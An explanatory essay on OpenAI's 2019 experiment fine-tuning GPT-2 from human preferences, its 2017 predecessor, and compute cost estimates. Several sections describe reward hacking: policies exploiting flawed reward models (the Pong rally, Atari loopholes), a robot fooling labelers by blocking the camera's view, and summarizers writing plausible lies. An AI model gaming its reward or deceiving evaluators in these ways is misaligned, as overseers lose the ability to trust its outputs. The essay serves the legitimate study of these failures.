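# Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences (2019) and the Limits of Modest Compute

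## The modest-compute claim and the 2019 GPT-2 experiment

In September 2019, eight researchers at OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an experiment on training a language model with human judgments. They started with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator of that year, that had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They gave it four tasks: continuing a book passage in a cheerful tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. Paid labelers compared the model's outputs, about 5,000 times for a style task and 60,000 times for a summarization task, and the researchers trained the model to write the kind of text the labelers preferred. They called their results "mixed". The labelers clearly preferred the restyled passages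 to the original model's, but the summaries consisted mostly of sentences copied from the source.

The experiment bears on an argument about the history of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from acting against the intentions of the people who build and use them. Many safety researchers came late to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The modest-compute claim holds that between 2014 and 2019 a researcher with a few graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which people train neural networks) could do deep learning research that mattered for safety, and therefore that a lack of computing power, or "compute", does not explain the delay. "Modest compute" means what one researcher or a small group could rent or own at the time, which was one to eight GPUs for days rather than a cluster for weeks.

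The claim could be right even if hardly anyone acted on it, since people may have avoided experiments for reasons unrelated to hardware. It would be wrong if researchers could learn little from the experiments they could run with modest compute and needed a large laboratory's machines for the instructive ones. The GPT-2 experiment may mark the point at which a few GPUs stopped being enough, because it depended on a network already trained on a very large amount of text.

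### Comparisons, reward models and policies

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and training makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, or even for a graceful backflip, though most people can recognize one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used people's choices instead of a formula. The paper, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, is the standard example of safety research done with modest compute.

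Their method trains two networks at once, a policy and a reward model. The policy controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game. Every so often, a person watches two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model learns from the comparisons collected so far to score any stretch of behavior, and its scores should predict which clip people would choose. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to get high scores from the reward model. People compare new clips from the changed policy, and the cycle repeats.

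A formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s connects the scores with the choices. If the reward model's scores add up to $R_1$ over the first clip and $R_2$ over the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

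A policy needs scores for millions of steps, far more than anyone could watch. The reward model makes the method practical because it can supply those scores after training on a small sample. On an Atari game, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or about 275,000 steps in a run of 50 million, roughly half a percent.

### What a run cost in 2017

On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 comparisons performed almost as well as one trained directly on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the policy learned a good deal on most of them. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a policy trained the same way on the game's own score, apparently because the labelers gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes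 and 5 hours of human time.

The researchers then taught behaviors that had no existing score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip.

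All this ran on very small networks. The reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units each. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues worked out the cost of an Atari run. Training took about a day on a rented machine with 16 CPUs and one Nvidia K80 GPU, which cost about $700 a month, so the compute came to about $25. Five thousand comparisons took people about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback thus already cost slightly more than compute, but Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on feedback would bring diminishing returns because the two costs were now about the same.

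This strongly supports the modest-compute claim, but the footnote gives the cost of only one successful run. It excludes failed attempts, repeated runs and the salaries of researchers at two of the best-funded laboratories in the field. An outsider's spending is a better test, and Rahtz (2018) recorded his in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He rebuilt the system as a side project, which he planned to finish in three months but which took about eight. He used 442 hours of GPU time and several thousand hours of ordinary processor time, some of it on his university's cluster, and paid about $850 for the computing time he rented.

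Rahtz was "horrified" by that bill, much of which was due to instability. Settings he had thought sound succeeded in only one run out of three, so he had to repeat every test several times. He guessed that someone would need about $25,000 in cloud credits, the amount an OpenAI training programme gave its participants, to not worry about compute at all. So an outsider could do this work, though not comfortably. He was also repeating a result he knew to be possible, which is easier than finding a new one. Still, looking back, he thought the hard part of research was coming up with ideas that were both interesting and tractable, rather than compute. That is roughly what one would expect if the modest-compute claim were right.

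A few GPUs were too few for some research well before anyone trained large language models. Reviewers often expected authors to test a new algorithm on the full set of 57 Atari games. Google Research's *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* reports that doing this for Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several earlier improvements, takes about 34,200 GPU hours, with five runs of each game and five days per run on one GPU. Eight GPUs would need almost six months. Christiano and colleagues used only seven games and, when real people gave the feedback, ran each game once. The claim is therefore safest for research that needs only a handful of games, such as showing that a method works at all or that it fails in an instructive way.

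### Fooling the reward model and fooling the labeler

The 2017 work had failures of both an ordinary and an instructive kind. In the game Qbert the policy never got past the first level with real human feedback, perhaps because clips of a second or two from that game are confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the project, listed Breakout beside Qbert as a game where the method "failed to work at all". (The paper is kinder to Breakout: when a program with access to the true score supplied the comparisons, the policy improved substantially, though it never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning.)

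In the table-tennis game Pong, when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the ball going back and forth forever. Leike and colleagues explained that as the policy changes, it gets into situations on which nobody has given feedback, so the reward model's predictions there are unreliable. Where the model predicts too high a reward, training pushes the policy towards the mistake. In this failure, called reward-model exploitation, the policy arrives at behavior that the reward model scores highly but people would reject.

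Another failure looks similar but has a different cause. OpenAI reported that researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen even though the gripper held nothing. The reward model correctly predicted what the evaluators would choose, but the evaluators were fooled. This is labeler exploitation, in which the policy arrives at outputs that labelers choose even though they are not what the researchers wanted.

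The two failures need different remedies. Fresh comparisons of the policy's current behavior can fix the Pong failure, because a person who sees the endless rally can rate it lower. They make the gripper failure worse, because every judgment by a deceived person reinforces the trick. OpenAI had to change what the evaluators saw, so it added thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth.

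The Pong failure is also why researchers care about when labels arrive. In offline collection, people judge only the original model's outputs, and training starts after they finish. In online collection, they judge the policy's latest outputs continuously while it trains. Batched collection is a compromise in which people label a large batch of outputs, the researchers train the policy on those labels, and people then label a new batch from the updated policy. After Pong, Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback in general has to be interwoven with training.

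### From games to text

Ziegler and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2017 paper, applied the same method to a pretrained language model. Before any training on a particular task, such a model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It can already attempt many tasks if given the right prompt. The researchers measured progress against GPT-2 without further training on the task, which is called the zero-shot model.

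The policy is now GPT-2 itself as it is being trained, and its actions are the tokens it writes. An episode is one prompt with one generated output and its score. A labeler reads a prompt with four possible outputs and picks the best, which gives more information for the time spent reading the prompt than a choice between two would. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy in small steps and clips any step that would be too large.

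A policy trained to score high for cheerfulness can drift into strings of happy words that no longer form sentences. The researchers therefore subtracted a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. For summaries, they also used a simple baseline called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the source. Lead-3 is crude but surprisingly hard to beat on news articles, because reporters put the main facts first.

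The largest departure from 2017 is the reward model. A network can start from random numbers and learn to score backflips from several hundred comparisons, but scoring summaries requires a knowledge of English that 60,000 comparisons cannot provide. Ziegler and colleagues therefore built the reward model out of GPT-2 too, with a new final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a text into a score. The number of comparisons needed stayed manageable because GPT-2 had already learned English in pretraining.

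### Why the researchers wanted language

Experiments with games and robots had shown that the method worked, but Ziegler and colleagues saw these settings as limited because people mostly express complicated ideas about values in words. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that announced the experiment, gave "don't lie" as an example of a criterion that training on language can represent. A program that writes summaries can break this rule in every sentence, but the rule has no place in an Atari game.

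The researchers also had specific safety proposals in mind for tasks that a person cannot judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who made the better case. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and hands those to AI assistants, and a model then learns to give the answers that the person and assistants would reach together. In recursive reward modeling, people use AI systems they have already trained to help evaluate the next ones. All three need a machine that can explain itself to a person. OpenAI wrote that debate and amplification "target the reasoning behind preferences", whereas a comparison records only the preference. The researchers did not think the language models of 2019 were ready for such work in full generality, and presented their experiment as a step towards it.

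Ziegler and colleagues also had a practical reason for using human feedback. Earlier researchers had used reinforcement learning to train summarizers on automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Optimizing for such a measure can make the summaries worse. For dialogue, it is hard even to define the goal without a human participant. Ziegler and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning could improve text only if the reward came from people.

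These are good reasons for wanting to work with language, and experiments on Pong with a few GPUs could not have served the same purposes. But the lessons the researchers learned did not necessarily all depend on language or on a model of GPT-2's size. They learned that a few thousand comparisons can teach a style, that a policy will exploit a faulty reward, that summarizers may copy when labelers reward copying, that labelers disagree a great deal, and that collecting labels during training is hard to manage. Some of this had precedents in 2017: the endless rally, the gripper in front of the camera, and contractors who gave inconsistent labels within a single run.

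## Three readings of what the experiment shows

The 2019 experiment can support three conclusions about modest compute. A few GPUs may no longer have been enough. Researchers may instead have been short of something else, such as good labels or access to a model. Or the experiment may have shown little that researchers could not have learned from smaller systems. Ziegler and colleagues supply premises for all three arguments, but the arguments are not the declared positions of particular people.

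### Compute ran out

The compute reading has three premises: the findings depended on fluent text, only large-scale pretraining could produce such text in 2019, and pretraining on that scale was beyond one researcher or a small group. If all three hold, the experiment marks the end of the period when a few GPUs were enough, at least for research on language.

The argument for the first premise is that people cannot judge the tone of gibberish. A labeler who has to pick the most cheerful of four garbled continuations will probably pick the least garbled one, and the reward model will learn little about cheerfulness. Fluency also makes some failures possible. Several models in the experiment wrote what Ziegler and colleagues called "natural, plausible-looking summaries that are often lies", and a model that cannot finish a sentence would not mislead people this way.

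*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) offers some evidence for the second premise. It discusses recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory forward. When trained to predict the next character, it reported, these networks could get spelling and punctuation right but changed topic so quickly that the text was "almost completely nonsensical". The paper's example dated from 2013, so it shows how much small networks needed to improve at that point, but not how much they had improved by 2019.

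The third premise could be true even if the fine-tuning was inexpensive. A researcher who downloads a pretrained network and adapts it on one GPU still relies on the cluster somebody else used to train it. In that case, small groups could do this kind of research only after a large laboratory had paid to train a model and released it.

Ziegler and colleagues also described their contribution partly in terms of scale. At the same time, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward for summaries from human ratings in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They did not fine-tune their pretrained text encoder, partly because that "requires much resources". Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they wanted to explore human feedback "more generally and at larger computational scale".

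### Something else ran out

On the data-and-access reading, the model was large, but its size did not limit what the researchers could learn. Ziegler and colleagues believed that "the limiting factor in our experiments is data quality". Even if OpenAI had used ten times as much compute, the labelers would still have rewarded copying, and a bigger model might have learned to copy more reliably.

The need for human labelers limited how often the researchers could repeat a run. They warned that one comparison between online and offline labels might be "largely noise", because runs varied a lot and were expensive to repeat. When a program supplied the labels for a smaller model, they ran the same experiment with five random seeds.

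Work on machine translation suggests that the quality of labels can matter more than their number. In an earlier project, researchers tried to improve translations of product titles using 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop. The results were disappointing, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked 16 university students to rate 800 translations. Using those ratings, they improved their system by more than one point on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The comparison is loose because the two projects translated different kinds of text.

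Labels are only one possible obstacle. A group with eight good GPUs would still have been stuck if the owner of a suitable model had kept it private. It might have had no money for labelers, whom OpenAI hired through Scale AI. Or it might have lacked the engineering time to build a system in which people label outputs while two networks train, where one bug can break the run. If any of these was the real obstacle, the modest-compute claim could be correct about hardware but of little use to a small group.

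### Little ran out

The small-model reading starts from the observation that many of the lessons are not specific to language. If people had already learned them from Atari agents, translation models or small recurrent networks, or could easily have done so, the experiment's contribution was to show familiar problems in a more realistic setting, and it was not a turning point for modest compute.

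In earlier work, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games using both comparisons and recordings of a human player. In one test, they froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new policies against them from scratch. In three of the games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new policies exploited loopholes in the reward models, and the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed. Human labels also produced worse results than simulated ones in some games, because labelers tried to encourage moves that looked promising and so taught the reward model something other than the aim of the game.

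The KL penalty has a precedent in music. Jaques and colleagues trained a recurrent network on melodies and kept a fixed copy. They then trained another network to follow rules of music theory, deducting reward when it moved away from the copy's note probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues used the same deduction, apart from a constant, and credited this work for it. Jaques and other collaborators also tried the penalty on conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), two months before OpenAI published its cheerful book passages. Their models kept to plausible language but became more polite and cheerful, presumably because people had responded well to that.

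Earlier work had also found disagreement between labelers. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement among their raters at 0.23 for ratings of single translations and 0.24 for choices between two, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Li and others had reached similar conclusions about collecting labels in batches in 2016, with a restricted dialogue task.

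### Two ideas in one experiment

One commentator has pointed out that OpenAI's preference work joins two almost unrelated ideas. One is to collect people's preferences between a language model's outputs and use them to improve the model. The other is a way to make a language model maximize a score that applies only to a finished output.

In pretraining, a language model gets a correction for every token it predicts. A reward model gives only one number for a whole summary, with no indication of which words raised or lowered it. Reinforcement learning can train the language model from that number alone, whatever its source. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 directly against a program that rated how positive a text was, with no labelers involved. Training a network to predict which summary people will choose, on the other hand, is ordinary supervised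 learning and doesn't require reinforcement learning.

Only the reward model connects preference learning to optimization, so a difficulty may come from just one of them. Disagreement between labelers would be a problem for any algorithm trained on preferences. The KL penalty is part of the optimization and would be useful even with a hand-written score. Reward-model exploitation requires both a learned score that is wrong in places because the data was limited and an optimizer strong enough to find those places.

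The same commentator doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, a person could mark the word "Canada", and training could make that word less likely in that context. If this worked, some of the compute and engineering in the 2019 experiment would have been needed for reinforcement learning in particular, not for learning from people in general. But marking words suits local mistakes best, because a summary that leaves out the main point has no single wrong word to mark.

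### Where the readings disagree

The compute reading holds only if the pretraining or the fine-tuning took more compute than one to eight GPUs could provide in days. Which of the two exceeded that limit matters, because a small group that was given the pretrained model could skip the pretraining. The data-and-access reading is more plausible if labels and salaries cost more than the fine-tuning. The small-model reading could be right regardless of what the experiment cost.

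Whether outsiders could get a suitable model and working code in late 2019 is also disputed. If they could, the data-and-access reading loses one of its bottlenecks, and the compute reading has to rest on small groups' dependence on a large laboratory. If they could not, even fine-tuning that needed little compute would have been useless to them.

Researchers can look up a good deal about cost and access. It is harder to tell whether the findings depended on a large pretrained model, and each finding has to be judged separately because such a model may have been necessary for one and irrelevant to another.

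### Three tests for each lesson

The **precedent test** is to check whether anyone had already shown the lesson on a smaller model. If someone had, the lesson could be learned without GPT-2, which is the best possible evidence for the small-model reading. The lack of a precedent is much weaker evidence against that reading, because perhaps nobody had tried.

A lesson from one task can also fail to apply to another. Christiano and colleagues had concluded from Pong that labels generally need to be collected during training, but in 2019 offline labels, collected beforehand, worked about as well as online ones for the style tasks. Anyone who had applied the Atari lesson to those tasks would have built a more complicated system for little benefit.

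Experiments with a small model can also require a lot of compute. The main comparison by Ibarz and colleagues covered nine games, three training setups that used comparisons and four amounts of feedback, with three runs of each combination, or 324 runs in total. If each run had taken a day on one GPU, as an Atari run did in 2017, eight GPUs would have needed about six weeks. This precedent shows that the lesson did not require a large network, but a small group might have had to use fewer games.

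The **replication test** is whether anyone later reproduced the lesson on a smaller model. A success shows that the larger model was not strictly necessary. It does not show that a researcher with the smaller model would have made the discovery in 2019, since someone repeating an experiment knows what to look for and often has better tools and settings that others have already found. A failure may only mean that the settings were poor.

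The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 has about a sixth as many parameters as the 774-million-parameter one, but both were pretrained on a very large body of text. If a lesson from the larger model reappears in the smaller one, it doesn't depend on the larger network, but it may still depend on the pretraining. Ruling that out would require finding the same lesson in a network without such pretraining.

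The **mechanism test** traces the causes step by step to check whether the lesson could arise without a model that already writes fluently. The case of the robot with its gripper in front of the camera required only a policy that could move and a person who judged by appearances. Fooling a reader with a smooth but false sentence requires something that can produce smooth sentences. It may not need to be a large model, since a program that copies human sentences would produce fluent text too.

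This test is useful where nobody has run the right experiment, but it relies on reasoning about neural networks, which is often wrong. The chain of causes may leave out a step that only matters in practice. A mechanism that could operate in a small model might also be too weak to detect there.

### Noticing a lesson and believing it

The people who ran an old experiment may have missed a lesson that is easy to see in it today, or they may have seen it and doubted that it would hold elsewhere. None of the tests can show which happened. Finding out requires evidence of what researchers wrote and did at the time.

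The KL penalty is a clear example of a lesson carried over from earlier research. Ziegler and colleagues took it from work on recurrent networks and used it in all their main experiments. The earlier evidence on weight sharing, in which the policy and the reward model use part of the same network, was negative. Ibarz and colleagues had listed it among the ideas that brought no significant improvement on Atari. Ziegler and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, still tried it several times with GPT-2 and could not get it to work. The Atari result had evidently not settled the question for language, and they may have had good reason to try again, since both of their networks started from the same pretrained model.

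Using a large model did not ensure that readers noticed every result either. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, summarized the GPT-2 experiment soon after it came out. It highlighted the need for less ambiguous labeling tasks and a sign error that had trained a model to produce the worst possible text. It reported that the summaries did about as well as lead-3, but did not mention that the model had mostly copied them from the source.

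## How GPT-2 was trained on preferences and how much compute it took

Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model on between 5,000 and 60,000 human choices. To train the policy, they had GPT-2 write 2 million texts, each of which several networks had to process. Training the policy therefore took most of the compute, and the amount can be roughly estimated.

### From four outputs to a score

Each comparison starts with a prompt, either 32 to 64 tokens from a novel for the style tasks or up to 500 tokens from a news article or Reddit post for the summaries. The original GPT-2 (or the partly trained policy, in online collection) then writes four outputs for the labeler to compare. Continuations are up to 24 tokens long and summaries up to 75.

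The reward model starts with GPT-2's parameters, except in its new final layer, where they are random. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra examined OpenAI's released code in detail for *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They found that the reward model computes a score after every token, but the code keeps only the last one, which is the only score based on the whole text.

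To connect the scores with the labeler's choice, the researchers extended the two-clip formula of 2017 to four outputs. If $r(x, y_i)$ is the score of output $y_i$ for prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the labeler picks output $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

This function is called a softmax. Training makes the average of $-\log P(b)$, the loss, as small as possible over the recorded choices. When all four scores are equal, each output has a 25% chance and the loss is 1.39. A one-point lead for the output that the labeler chose raises its probability to 48% and lowers the loss to 0.74, and a two-point lead gives 71% and 0.34. (The paper prints the loss without the minus sign, but minimizing that version would give the labelers' favorites the lowest scores.)

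The researchers trained the reward model on the labels only once, because a large network can easily memorize a small dataset over repeated passes. They used batches of 8 comparisons for the style tasks and 32 for the summaries, which comes to 625 updates for 5,000 labels and 1,875 for 60,000.

Adding the same number to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the labels don't determine the scores' overall level. The researchers rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs. For example, if the raw scores had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the code would multiply each score by 0.5 and subtract 1.5. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the original model's average. Without a common scale, the same KL penalty could be severe in one run and negligible in another.

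### Training the policy against the score

Let $\pi$ stand for the policy and $\rho$ for the original model. With the KL penalty deducted, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ and $\rho(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the original model write output $y$ after prompt $x$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the original. Suppose the policy has become 100 times more likely than GPT-2 to write a particular summary. The logarithm is then 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value for news articles, the deduction is 0.46 points, or almost half a standard deviation of the score. With $\beta = 0.03$, the value for Reddit posts, it is only 0.14.

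The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the code can apply the penalty token by token. In an example from Hugging Face, an update changes the log-probabilities of three tokens by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. The policy gets a small bonus for the first two tokens, which became less likely, and a larger deduction for the third, which became more likely. The changes add up to 0.26, so this three-token text is now about 30% more likely. The reward model's score is added only at the last token.

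Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy's outputs coherent, varied, and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

A fixed $\beta$ did not always have the same effect. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers chose the distance instead and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after every batch:

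$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_\text{target}}{\text{KL}_\text{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

$\text{KL}_t$ is the current distance, the average log ratio over the policy's own outputs. The target was 10 nats for the cheerful continuations and 6 for the descriptive ones (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). With a target of 6, a policy at 6.6 is 10% too far away, and $\beta$ rises by 1%. A policy at 9 is 50% too far away, but the clip limits the error to 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. About 35 steps of 2% double $\beta$, and a style run has about 1,950 batches.

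Each batch holds 1,024 episodes for a style task and 512 for summarization. The policy writes the outputs, the other networks process them, and PPO then makes four passes over the batch, with one update per pass. An additional output of the policy network predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes tokens more likely when they lead to more reward than predicted, and less likely when they lead to less. PPO also compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the text. Raising or lowering that probability by more than about 20% brings no further gain in the training objective. Over 2 million episodes, this produces about 7,800 updates for a style task and 15,600 for summarization.

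The code always generates the full number of tokens, so the researchers cut each continuation at the first period between tokens 16 and 24 to get complete sentences. An output with no period in that range got a fixed score of −1, regardless of how positive it was.

### Why the reward model stayed a separate network

Ziegler and colleagues tried to make the policy and the reward model share one network. They hoped that training the policy would also improve the reward model, and that a reward model that kept pace with the policy would be harder to exploit.

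The attempt to use a shared network for the policy and reward model failed because the policy had far more data. The policy trained on 2 million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, or one for every 33 episodes. In a shared network, the policy's updates keep changing the parameters that the reward model's scores depend on. To keep the scores accurate, the researchers would have had to train on the same labels many times, and the network would have started to memorize them. More labels might have solved the problem, but labels were scarce.

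Keeping the networks separate takes more memory. At ordinary 32-bit precision, 774 million parameters take up 3.1 gigabytes. A network in training needs about four times as much, because the computer also stores a proposed change for every parameter and two running averages for Adam, the algorithm that applies the changes. The policy therefore needs about 12 gigabytes. The original model and the reward model, which don't change while the policy trains, add 3.1 gigabytes each, for a total of almost 19 before any of them processes a token. OpenAI may have used less, since the researchers thanked a colleague for help with low-precision training. A shared network would have saved one copy of the parameters, but the experiment would still have needed much the same kind of machine.

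### Estimating the number of operations

Ziegler and colleagues did not publish their hardware, running times or total compute, so the figures below are rough estimates based on their settings, not OpenAI's own numbers.

A common rule of thumb is that a language model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about six, because working out how to change the parameters costs about twice as much as processing the token. In each episode, the policy writes the text and then probably processes it again to record its probabilities. The original model computes its own probabilities, and the reward model computes a score. That makes four forward passes at two operations each, or 8. PPO's four training passes at six operations each add 24, for a total of 32:

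$$\text{operations} \approx 32 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

A style episode has 88 tokens (64 for the prompt and 24 for the continuation), and a summarization episode has up to 575. For 2 million episodes and a model with 774 million parameters, that works out to about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations for a style run and $3 \times 10^{19}$ for a summarization run.

These numbers are easier to judge against the V100, Nvidia's main data-center GPU at the time, which can do up to 125 trillion low-precision operations per second. Real programs reach only part of that speed. Eight V100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would complete about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week, which is a reasonable upper limit for modest compute.

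| Stage (774 million parameters) | Tokens | Operations | Eight V100s at a quarter of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One style run | 176 million | $4 \times 10^{18}$ | 5 hours |
| One summarization run | 1.15 billion | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | 32 hours |
| Pretraining, one pass over the text | 10 billion | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | 2 days |
| Pretraining, twenty passes | 200 billion | $9 \times 10^{20}$ | 6 weeks |

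The fine-tuning estimates are somewhat low because they omit reward model training. This hardly matters for a style task, where one pass over 5,000 labels takes about 0.2% as much compute as training the policy. But in the online summarization runs, the researchers trained the reward model 20 times, each time starting from the original GPT-2 and using all the labels collected so far. This adds 20% to 45% to the compute estimate, depending on how many labels they had at the start. For the style tasks, they also trained GPT-2 beforehand on a collection of novels containing roughly a billion words. One pass over the collection would take about as much compute as a style run, though all the style runs could use the resulting model.

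PPO's training passes account for an estimated three quarters of the operations. *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, from the experiment-logging company Weights & Biases, gives timings for a similar setup. The PPO updates took most of the time, followed by text generation, so the estimated proportions are at least plausible.

The compute used for pretraining is harder to estimate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the compute behind AI models, puts GPT-2 below $10^{23}$ operations, but that limit is about a hundred times the largest figure in the table. The table's figures are instead based on the assumption that OpenAI's training text, about 40 gigabytes collected from the web, comes to roughly ten billion tokens. The estimate also depends heavily on the number of passes through the text, which OpenAI did not publish. Eight V100s could finish one pass within a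 week, but not more than three. Language models of that time usually went through their text many times, so pretraining probably took at least ten times as much compute as a summarization run.

This amount of compute was large for a small group in 2019, but it later came to look small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) used GPT-2's training compute as an example of a "stringent" limit on what developers might be allowed to use.

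### What happened on real machines

OpenAI released code for the offline version of the experiment, but only for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In its instructions, which are on Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences* page, OpenAI wrote that it had tested training on rented Google machines with eight V100s. The Hugging Face researchers got this code to run in 2023, but only on eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, which only Amazon offered for rent, at $31.212 an hour. The code ran out of memory on a single V100 and on eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each, and it was too old for newer A100 GPUs.

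Intermediate results from processing many texts at once filled most of the memory. The model is small, and each parameter takes four bytes, so the policy and its training data need only about 2 gigabytes and the other two networks half a gigabyte each. The code splits a batch of 1,024 texts across the eight GPUs, and each GPU processes its 128 texts all at once. For every token, the network computes a number for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next. One copy of these numbers for 128 texts takes up 2.3 gigabytes, and training has to hold many other intermediate results as well. Programs can avoid this with gradient accumulation, which means processing a few texts at a time and adding up the proposed changes before applying them, but OpenAI's code did not include it. The need for eight large GPUs was therefore partly a result of how OpenAI had written the program, and a patient outsider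 could have rewritten it for smaller ones.

Summarization training took much longer than the ideal estimate. One run on Reddit posts took almost four days and would cost about $3,000 at Amazon's price. The GPUs were busy only about 30% of the time.

Hugging Face's post does not give the model's size in that run, but it was almost certainly the 124-million-parameter one. Ziegler and colleagues stated that their public code works only with that model. In *lm-human-preference-details*, GitHub user vwxyzjn's repository for the reproduction, the command that plots runs of OpenAI's original program selects runs labeled "124M" for the Reddit task and the two style tasks. Weights & Biases' *Regression Report* uses the same label for runs of the original program.

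For a model of this size, the formula gives about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which eight V100s at a quarter of their peak speed would finish in about five hours. The run took almost twenty times as long, so the GPUs averaged only a little over 1% of their peak speed. Idle time explains part of this. GPUs are also inefficient at generating text because they have to finish each token before starting the next. In addition, the 125-trillion figure applies only to low-precision arithmetic, and a V100 is about eight times slower at 32-bit precision.

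The style tasks came closer to the estimate. vwxyzjn copied into the repository a log entry from a run of the original program on the cheerful-continuation task, which shows an elapsed time of 16,212. If the unit is seconds and the entry comes from near the end of the run, training took about four and a half hours and cost about $140. That is about six times as long as the 45 minutes or so that the formula gives at a quarter of peak speed.

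### Scaling up to 774 million parameters

The model in the 2019 paper has 6.2 times as many parameters as the one Hugging Face timed. If the running time grew in proportion, a summarization run would take about 25 days on eight V100s and cost almost $19,000. This estimate is probably too high, because a larger model gives the GPUs more work for each token and so leaves them idle less often. If only the 30% of the run when the GPUs are busy grew with the model, and the idle time stayed the same, the run would take about ten days and cost $7,700. A program that reached a quarter of the GPUs' peak speed would take 32 hours and cost about $1,000.

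The actual figure could be anywhere in this range. OpenAI had its own code for the large model, help with low-precision arithmetic, and perhaps more than eight GPUs. It also trained the summarizers online, which meant pausing policy training whenever the labelers fell behind. The Hugging Face figure comes from one run, at 2023 prices, and the researchers found the training "brittle". The reward rose, but they couldn't reproduce the copying that Ziegler and colleagues had reported, so the run may have differed from the original in other ways too. The released program would also have needed changes to fit the larger model into memory.

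A style run at 774 million parameters would take between 5 and 28 hours on eight V100s and cost between $150 and $900. According to OpenAI's post, a faulty run on the cheerful-continuation task finished while the researchers were asleep. If that run used a model that size, OpenAI could train it on a style overnight, although on an unknown number of GPUs.

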